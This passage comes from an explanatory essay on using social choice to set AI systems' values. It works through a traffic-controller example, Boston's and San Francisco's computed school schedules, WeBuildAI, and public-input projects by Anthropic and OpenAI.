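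The rule also gives people a reason to misstate their forecasts. Suppose group 1 believes a heavy count has a 52% chance, and group 2 believes it has a 50% chance. The city switches from B to A once group 1's share passes about .58. If both groups report honestly, one week's count hardly changes the weights, so the city runs B whatever the count is. If group 1 claims 75% instead, a heavy count raises its share to .60 and the city runs A. Group 1 then expects about 5.6 instead of 4.6. Critch lists such incentives among the problems still to solve.

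He also lists two limits of the theorem: it sets no minimum for what each side gets, and it assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If group 2 learned that group 1 had seen the plans for the ring road, it would want to know what they showed before betting against group 1.

### A vote held only once

The original bypass gamble attracts both groups only if the vote is final. Suppose group 2 is larger, and the residents can vote again once they know whether the bypass will open. If it opens, group 2 restores the old lights and everybody gets 5. If it doesn't, group 2 keeps the new policy and gets 10. Group 1 now expects .9 × 5 + .1 × 0 = 4.5, less than the 5 it already has, so it opposes the change from the start. Critch and Russell point out more generally that contracts of this kind depend on the parties' willingness to honour them after the implicit bets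 have been settled.

A binding vote for a policy with shifting weights would determine how the lights behave and also commit the city to future transfers of influence. Nobody could reverse those transfers at a later ballot, not even residents who moved in afterwards and never accepted the bet. The city could instead keep the weights on people's utilities fixed and use observations only to improve its forecasts. That policy may not be Pareto-optimal by the residents' own forecasts, but the city loses little by this if spurious unanimity is not a reason to choose a policy.

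The ballot could also ask separately which policy residents want if the bypass opens and which they want if it doesn't. In the gamble, the two groups would then vote against each other on both questions, and their apparent agreement would disappear. This follows the view of some welfare economists, whom Mongin calls the ex post school, that unanimity counts only once people no longer disagree about probabilities. Separate questions show the conflict but don't resolve it, since a larger group 2 would win both votes. The number of questions also grows quickly with the number of uncertain events. Critics of the ex post school also point out that outcomes are never final. Residents who know that the bypass has opened can still disagree about how many drivers will use it.

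## What happens when real groups are consulted?

In the traffic example, 100 known residents all vote, and they know how each policy scores. In a real consultation, somebody first has to decide whose opinions count, and many affected people never answer. Even people who agree on the objectives may reject the policy that follows from them.

### Who gets a vote?

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers can't leave every ethical decision to society. Before any vote, they have to decide whose views count (standing), how to identify those views (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation). On standing, for example, only men could vote on whether to give American women the vote when women first gained it. Baum's later paper treats all three decisions as targets of manipulation.

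About a quarter of the world's population is under 15. Baum thinks it may not matter much if children have no vote, as long as their parents do, because parents invest heavily in their children's success. But parents may not vote as their children would. Suppose the city offers A, B and C, uses plurality voting, and gives votes to 16 children who use the school crossing. If the children vote for themselves and share group 3's ranking, C wins with 41 votes to 40 for A. If their parents belong to group 1 and fill in the children's ballots to match their own, A wins with 56 votes. If the city adds D and uses a rule that elects the Condorcet winner, D wins in both cases.

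Future residents can't vote. Baum warns that a process limited to people alive today will probably neglect them, because people usually care less about benefits that come later. The city could appoint a proxy to vote for future residents, but it would have to choose the proxy and decide how many votes the proxy gets. Future generations could vastly outnumber the living, so a proxy with one vote for each future person could outvote everyone alive today.

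Animals raise a similar problem. Baum imagines livestock-managing robots that learn their values only from people and therefore continue the cruelty of factory farming. Researchers could watch how cows behave or scan their brains, but they would need sweeping assumptions to turn the results into a ballot. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that appointed people might represent animals and small children.

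Engineers can also protect people who can't vote, such as future residents, by adding an objective like low emissions. The Pareto front will then include low-emission policies, but today's voters can still choose a different policy.

Baum concludes that the case for basing an AI system's ethics on social choice is weak. He shows that social choice can't spare designers from making ethical decisions, as some may hope. A better reason for using it is that people should have a say in what affects them. He accepts this reason only in a weakened form, because voting reduces how much designers impose their own views but doesn't prevent it. The reduction may be large for a city, which can use its existing electoral roll to settle most questions about whose views count without involving the engineers. A company whose chatbot has users all over the world has no such list.

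### Should some votes count for more?

In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) doubt that all stakeholders should always have equal weight, because a resident who lives beside the junction has more at stake than one who drives through it once a month. They also point out that equal treatment guarantees very little, since a system that ignores everyone treats everyone equally. They would let the weights differ between decisions and have a democratic body set them, such as a deliberative council with expert advisers.

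Small changes in weight can have large effects. Suppose the members of group 2 live beside the road. If each of their votes counts one and a half times, the group has 52.5 votes, and D still beats B by 65 to 52.5. If each counts double, the group has 70 of the 135 votes and can win every majority decision alone. The city could check for such effects before setting the weights, but officials could also use that knowledge to choose weights that produce the result they want.

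Min Kyung Lee and colleagues let participants set the weights in *WeBuildAI* (2019). They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh that sends donated food to organisations serving people in need. The participants were donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's own staff. The system worked as follows:

1. Each participant compared pairs of possible recipients, which differed in features such as distance, poverty and how recently they had received food. A learning algorithm turned the answers into a model of that person's priorities.
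2. Participants could also write explicit rules, and then choose whichever version represented them better.
3. For each new donation, every participant's model ranked the possible recipients, and a Borda count combined the rankings.

When participants decided how much weight each group should have, they gave the charity's staff nearly half of the total. So people may think it fair for those who run a service to have more influence than those who use it. But only participants set the weights, so the researchers had already decided who had a say when they chose the participants.

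Lee and colleagues report that participants felt their models represented their beliefs, and that the process improved both the fairness of the procedure and the distribution of food. The study was small, and its participants had agreed to spend several sessions on it. Unlike the Moral Machine system, which averaged everybody's weights, the process kept each person's model separate until the vote. However, the models voted on one donation at a time, and nobody chose between complete policies for distributing food. As in the vote on three traffic situations, separate decisions can add up to a policy that everyone would trade for another.

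### Decisions before the vote

By the time residents vote on Pareto-optimal policies, somebody has already made most of the decisions that shape the system. Bachmann and colleagues identify eight points at which developers could consult stakeholders. The last column of the table applies them to the traffic controller.

| Decision | What stakeholders could settle | In the traffic example |
|---|---|---|
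| Authorisation | Whether to use AI for this purpose, and what standards it must meet | Whether a learned controller may run the lights |
| Data | What the system learns from | Whether to film pedestrians |
| Labels | What the data mean and whose judgment to trust | What counts as a near-accident |
| Type of model | How important it is that people can explain the system, or that it uses little energy | Whether officials must be able to explain each change of the lights |
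| Objectives | What the system tries to achieve | Whether to measure quiet |
| Fine-tuning | Which values guide later adjustments | How to correct behaviour that residents find unacceptable |
| Deployment | Whether the finished system meets the standards | Whether a trial was safe enough |
| Operation | What information and principles the system uses while running | Whether to track phones to count cars |

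For the first decision, they suggest that stakeholders agree in advance on what a system must achieve before anyone may use it. Stakeholders could choose a few measures in a multiwinner election, then set each threshold at the median of their proposals so extreme proposals have little effect. How to choose measures and thresholds together, with some guarantee of fairness, is an open problem.

They also propose testing whether a consultation has helped by comparing its result with what the system would have done without it. Suppose the engineers would have run D. If the city instead consults the residents and uses plurality, it runs A, which is worse by a majority standard because 60 of the 100 residents prefer D to A.

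Bachmann and colleagues offer a framework but don't test it with real people. A city would struggle to hold eight consultations for every system it buys. If it can hold only two, authorisation and objectives seem the best choices, because a later vote can't restore an objective that nobody measured.

### Boston: agreement on objectives, protest at the result

In 2017, Boston's school district tried to change the start times of its 125 public schools. Each bus can serve several schools in a row, so the start times affect how many buses the district needs. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin built a system to find a new schedule, which they describe in *From School Buses to Start Times* (2019). The system used optimisation, not machine learning. The researchers wrote a formula for each objective, the district could vary the weight given to each one, and a computer searched for schedules with a good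 weighted total.

Most of the existing school start times dated from 1990. About 74% of high-school students started before 8:00, although research links early starts to poor health and weaker results among teenagers. Elementary schools in richer neighbourhoods tended to start later. According to WGBH's *Parents Demand District Ditch Early Classes for Elementary Students* (2017), Superintendent Tommy Chang said the old system had privileged white elementary pupils.

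In autumn 2016, the district began by asking parents and staff to rate 11 possible start times, from 7:00 to 9:30, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers rescaled each person's ratings so that the favourite time scored 1 and the least favourite 0, and the district gave parents' ratings twice the weight of staff ratings. More than 10,000 people responded, according to WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017).

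Families surveyed tended to favour times between 8:00 and 8:30 but disagreed widely, even within a single school. Because buses have to serve schools at different times, not every school can have a popular slot. Each extra point of average satisfaction could require dozens of buses and cost tens of millions of dollars. Since any time would have supporters and critics at every school, the district decided that the average satisfaction score wasn't very meaningful and stopped optimising for it.

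Instead, it asked the community about broader values and settled on four objectives, to be pursued fairly:

- more high-school students starting after 8:00
- fewer elementary pupils finishing after 4:00
- priority for schools where many children have special needs
- lower transport costs, with the savings going to classrooms

The researchers explored tens of thousands of trade-offs. The proposed schedule would have cut the share of high-school students starting before 8:00 from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 from 33% to 15%. It would also have freed up to an estimated $18 million for classrooms. The school committee voted unanimously for the change on 6 December, according to Boston magazine's *Boston Public Schools Won’t Change Start Times in 2018*. Bertsimas and colleagues describe this as a vote on the criteria that all future schedules should optimise.

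Families saw the list of new times the following evening. WBUR (2017) counted 105 schools whose times would change. Seventeen of them, mostly for younger children, would open at least two hours earlier. One elementary school would finish at 1:55 instead of 4:10, and a parent there expected to pay thousands of dollars more for after-school care. The Henderson School, which teaches children with serious medical needs alongside others, would open at 7:15 instead of 8:30, although the district had promised to make exceptions for such schools. A petition against the changes gathered more than 4,500 signatures within days.

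On 22 December, Chang withdrew the schedule. He wrote in a letter that it would have disrupted families more than the district intended (Dorchester Reporter, *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*).

The order of the decisions helps explain the protest. People had supported objectives such as later starts for teenagers before they knew what those objectives would mean for their own children. Many of the protesters still supported the later high-school starts. A vote on priorities carries the same risk, because residents who approve the weights may object to the resulting policy. San Francisco's school board also approved a principle before the details. *Optimization Meets Participation* recounts that the board agreed in December 2020 to switch to geographic zones for assigning children to schools, without fixing the boundaries, and that researchers then helped it choose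 a map.

The four objectives also left out disruption. The model could limit changes from the current times, and Bertsimas and colleagues say they explored this option with the district. But a schedule can be Pareto-optimal in the four objectives and still impose two-hour changes that a slightly more expensive schedule would avoid. The citywide percentages didn't show that the burden would fall heavily on a few schools.

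People also disagreed about what would be fair. Chang presented the change as correcting old inequities, but the Boston NAACP and other groups said it would disproportionately harm families of colour, according to Metro's *Boston Public Schools will not implement new school start times*. Both claims could be true if the new times were more equal but poorer parents found it harder to rearrange their work.

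The protest doesn't prove that most families opposed the schedule. The petition included only people who chose to sign it, and families who would gain from the schedule had less reason to organise. The teachers' union pointed out that the withdrawal was bad news for schools that finish after 4:10 and for families who had welcomed later high-school starts. To learn which schedule most families preferred, the district would have had to put both schedules to a vote.

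### San Francisco: officials choose from computed schedules

San Francisco's school district asked for help with the same problem in December 2020. A new state law required later starts for older students by autumn 2022, and the city's schools had as many as 18 different start times. Arthur Delarue, Zhen Lian and Sébastien Martin changed the method after Boston, according to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now teaches. They used a simpler estimate of bus costs, which made the calculation much faster, and looked for many good schedules instead of a single best one. They put the results in a spreadsheet where officials could tick boxes to add requirements and see which schedules remained.

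| | Boston | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Schools | 125 | 133 |
| Time to compute a schedule | About 30 minutes | Tens of seconds |
| How officials explored the options | Through scenarios that researchers prepared | By themselves, in a spreadsheet |
| Estimated savings | Up to $18 million | Nearly $5.5 million a year |
| Result | Withdrawn after about two weeks | In use from 2021 |

By April 2021, the district had settled on three start times, 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30. Officials had also used the tool to line up the finishing times of nearby elementary schools so that their teachers could train together. They could check whether such a change was affordable without waiting for the researchers. In *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, Delarue, Lian and Martin argue from a mathematical model that reducing officials' dependence on researchers is the key to a good process, and that it matters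 more than making either team faster at its own work.

This comes close to the decision support that Hayes and colleagues recommend, in which people choose directly from a computed set, but it was not a public vote. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) says district leaders explored the schedules. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) lists parents and principals among the users, so families may have had some part. It also attributes Boston's failure to stakeholders feeling excluded, although Boston had offered a survey, public meetings and a website.

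The comparison can't show how much the spreadsheet contributed to San Francisco's success. The law required San Francisco to change its times, whereas Boston could keep its old ones. San Francisco's schools were also teaching online in 2020–21, so families had to form new routines when the buildings reopened. Delarue calls this an opportunity to start with a clean slate.

A 2022 survey asked parents and staff at elementary schools about the new times. INFORMS reports that it covered almost 28,000 people and that more than half were in favour. *Surprise?* (2023), a student poster about the survey, reports average satisfaction of 3.26 out of 5, where 3 is neutral, from 6,304 responses, 531 of which were blank on this question. African American families averaged 2.98, and American Indian and Alaska Native families 2.90. The two totals don't match, and if the larger one counts everybody who received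 the survey, fewer than a quarter replied. Either way, an average slightly above neutral suggests that families tolerated the schedule more than they welcomed it.

### What AI companies have asked the public

AI companies have consulted the public about principles and sample answers. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 American adults used Polis, an online platform where people propose short statements and vote on each other's. The researchers turned statements with broad support into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a language model. They then trained one model on the public's list and another on Anthropic's own list.

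The two lists shared about half their ideas. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the model based on the public's list showed less social bias. The vote didn't oblige Anthropic to release that model, but the company later used one of the project's principles, on respect for people with disabilities, in its Claude 3 models.

On Polis, people vote on each statement separately, so they don't have to choose between good things that conflict. Almost every resident in the traffic example would agree that the lights should keep cars moving, keep streets quiet and protect pedestrians. Those votes would give the city no reason to choose A over B.

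In 2023, OpenAI offered grants of $100,000 each to ten outside teams that were developing democratic ways to set rules for AI. In 2025, it asked about 1,000 people from a range of countries to rank possible answers to difficult prompts. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and changed the document in some places where the two differed. OpenAI decided which changes to accept. Ranking complete answers forces people to make trade-offs, but only for one prompt at a time.

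Conitzer and colleagues cite early work by both companies as more principled than letting researchers write a constitution by themselves. But none of these projects let people choose between finished models or required the company to follow the result. Bachmann and colleagues wrote in 2026 that a small number of people still made many of the important decisions about AI systems.

A vote between finished models would be harder to organise than a vote on traffic lights, because nobody can judge a neural network by inspecting its weights, and a chatbot behaves differently in every conversation. But a company could train three versions that balance its objectives differently, let a representative group use each for a week, and then ask the group to rank them. Voters would then at least have seen the trade-offs they were voting on.

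### Getting an answer that means something

Low or uneven turnout can decide a close vote. In the traffic example, if a fifth of group 1 doesn't reply, A drops to 32 first places and B wins under plurality with 35. In Boston, schools with more disadvantaged students had lower response rates. The researchers dealt with small samples by adding three imaginary parents to every school, with preferences matching the citywide average. If three real parents at a school give a time an average score of .8 and the citywide average is .4, the school's adjusted score is .6. This reduces random error but may make schools with few replies look more like the rest of the city than they are.

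The most active participants can dominate even when anyone can take part. Baum gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter that learned from the people who wrote to it. A small, persistent group taught it obscenities that many others didn't want. One vote per person might have prevented this, but it doesn't help if most people never vote.

Those who do reply may not understand the question. Mission Local describes a parent who couldn't make sense of a San Francisco school district survey, although he was a lawyer and a native English speaker. Some Spanish-speaking parents had trouble with it too. Conitzer and colleagues think a good format should be natural to use, reveal what people want, and produce something developers can use to train a system. A comment box usually does only the first two. Developers can train a system on a list of weights for speed, quiet and safety, but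 most people don't think in weights. They are more likely to say that a child's school shouldn't start before 8:30.

Bertsimas and colleagues report that their curve of satisfaction against bus costs first let Boston's school district see, or even measure, any of the trade-offs between schedules. But those officials had researchers to explain the curve and months to think about it. Residents would probably need more help to read a similar chart on a ballot, and a chart with three objectives is harder to draw and to read.

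Drossman and colleagues tested whether a conversation works better than a form. They built AI agents that suggest school schedules and had them talk to AI agents playing principals, parents and officials. Each simulated stakeholder had a hidden utility function but spoke in everyday language, and the task was to find the best of 59,049 schedules for ten schools. Over nearly 3,500 conversations, the pairs reached the stakeholder's best schedule 65% of the time, compared with 17% when limited to one exchange. The gap remained even when the stakeholder tried to mention everything relevant at the start.

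This suggests that one-off surveys miss much of what people want, but the evidence comes from simulated people whose preferences never changed. Each conversation also involved only one stakeholder. A city that learned each family's ideal schedule this way would still have to reconcile the schedules, and Boston's survey had already shown that they conflict.

The answer can also depend on the method of measurement. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much less people value future gains and losses than present ones. The estimated discount rates ranged from −6% (valuing the future slightly more than the present) to infinity (not valuing it at all). He also imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learns from her driving will go fast, while one that asks her how people should drive will save energy. Similarly, a traffic controller that inferred residents' weights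 from how they drive would count their impatience but not their disapproval of it.

Wording can change people's choices even when the facts are identical. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the results were described as lives saved, 72% chose to save 200 people for certain over a gamble with the same expected result. When the same results were described as deaths, only 22% chose the certain option. A city could therefore change how many people vote for policy A by describing the policy's safety record as accidents avoided or as accidents caused.

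The order of the options has a smaller effect. Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick studied Ohio's 1992 elections, in which the order of names varied between precincts, and found that candidates often did better when listed first, by about 2.5 percentage points on average. A city can remove most of this advantage by printing ballots with the options in different orders, but there is no similar way to make a description neutral.

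Some people's preferences also change once they have lived with a policy. Before Stockholm began a trial of road charges in January 2006, polls showed that most residents opposed them. After seven months with less traffic, a majority in the city voted to keep the charges. A city could run each policy on its shortlist for a few weeks before the vote. Short trials might understate support for policies that take longer to get used to, and some changes are too disruptive to try. For example, parents can't arrange new childcare for three school schedules in one term.

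### Does discussion make majorities more consistent?

Discussion before a vote can give people time to understand the options. Some theorists also hope it makes majority cycles less likely, because people who still disagree about the best policy may come to agree on what they disagree about. If everyone places the options along the same line, their preferences may become single-peaked, and single-peaked preferences can't produce a cycle.

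Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean tested whether deliberation brings people's rankings closer to single-peakedness in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013). They used data from Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, reads balanced information, discusses the issue in small groups, questions experts and then answers again. For each poll, the researchers found the ordering of the options that made the most participants' rankings single-peaked, and recorded the share of participants whose rankings fitted it. This share tended to rise after deliberation, and rose more on issues that had received little public attention and among participants who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Participants did not generally agree more afterwards about which option was best.

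In the traffic example, the best ordering of A, B and C has B in the middle. Groups 1 and 2 fit it because neither ranks B last, so the share is 75%. Suppose 16 members of group 3 come to see B as a compromise between A and C after a discussion, and rank the policies C, B, A instead of C, A, B. The share rises to 91%. B now beats A by 51 to 49 and still beats C, so the cycle is gone, although nobody has changed their favourite.

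A high share doesn't guarantee this result. If 45 residents rank the policies A, B, C, 49 rank them B, C, A and the remaining 6 rank them C, A, B, then 94% fit the same ordering. But A beats B by 51 to 49, B beats C by 94 to 6, and C beats A by 55 to 45.

Soroush Rafiee Rad and Olivier Roy argued in 2021, from computer simulations, that the hopeful view of deliberation needs qualifying. The evidence from real polls also applies mainly to issues people hadn't thought about much. Traffic priorities might be such an issue before anyone proposes a change, but by mid-December 2017 school start times in Boston were no longer one. A city that wants the benefits of discussion should therefore probably hold the discussion before publishing a favoured policy.

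A Deliberative Poll also typically involves only a few hundred people. If a large city then lets every resident vote, the result will mostly reflect the preferences of people who missed the discussion. If it lets only the sample decide, the voters will be better informed, but the other residents won't have a vote.
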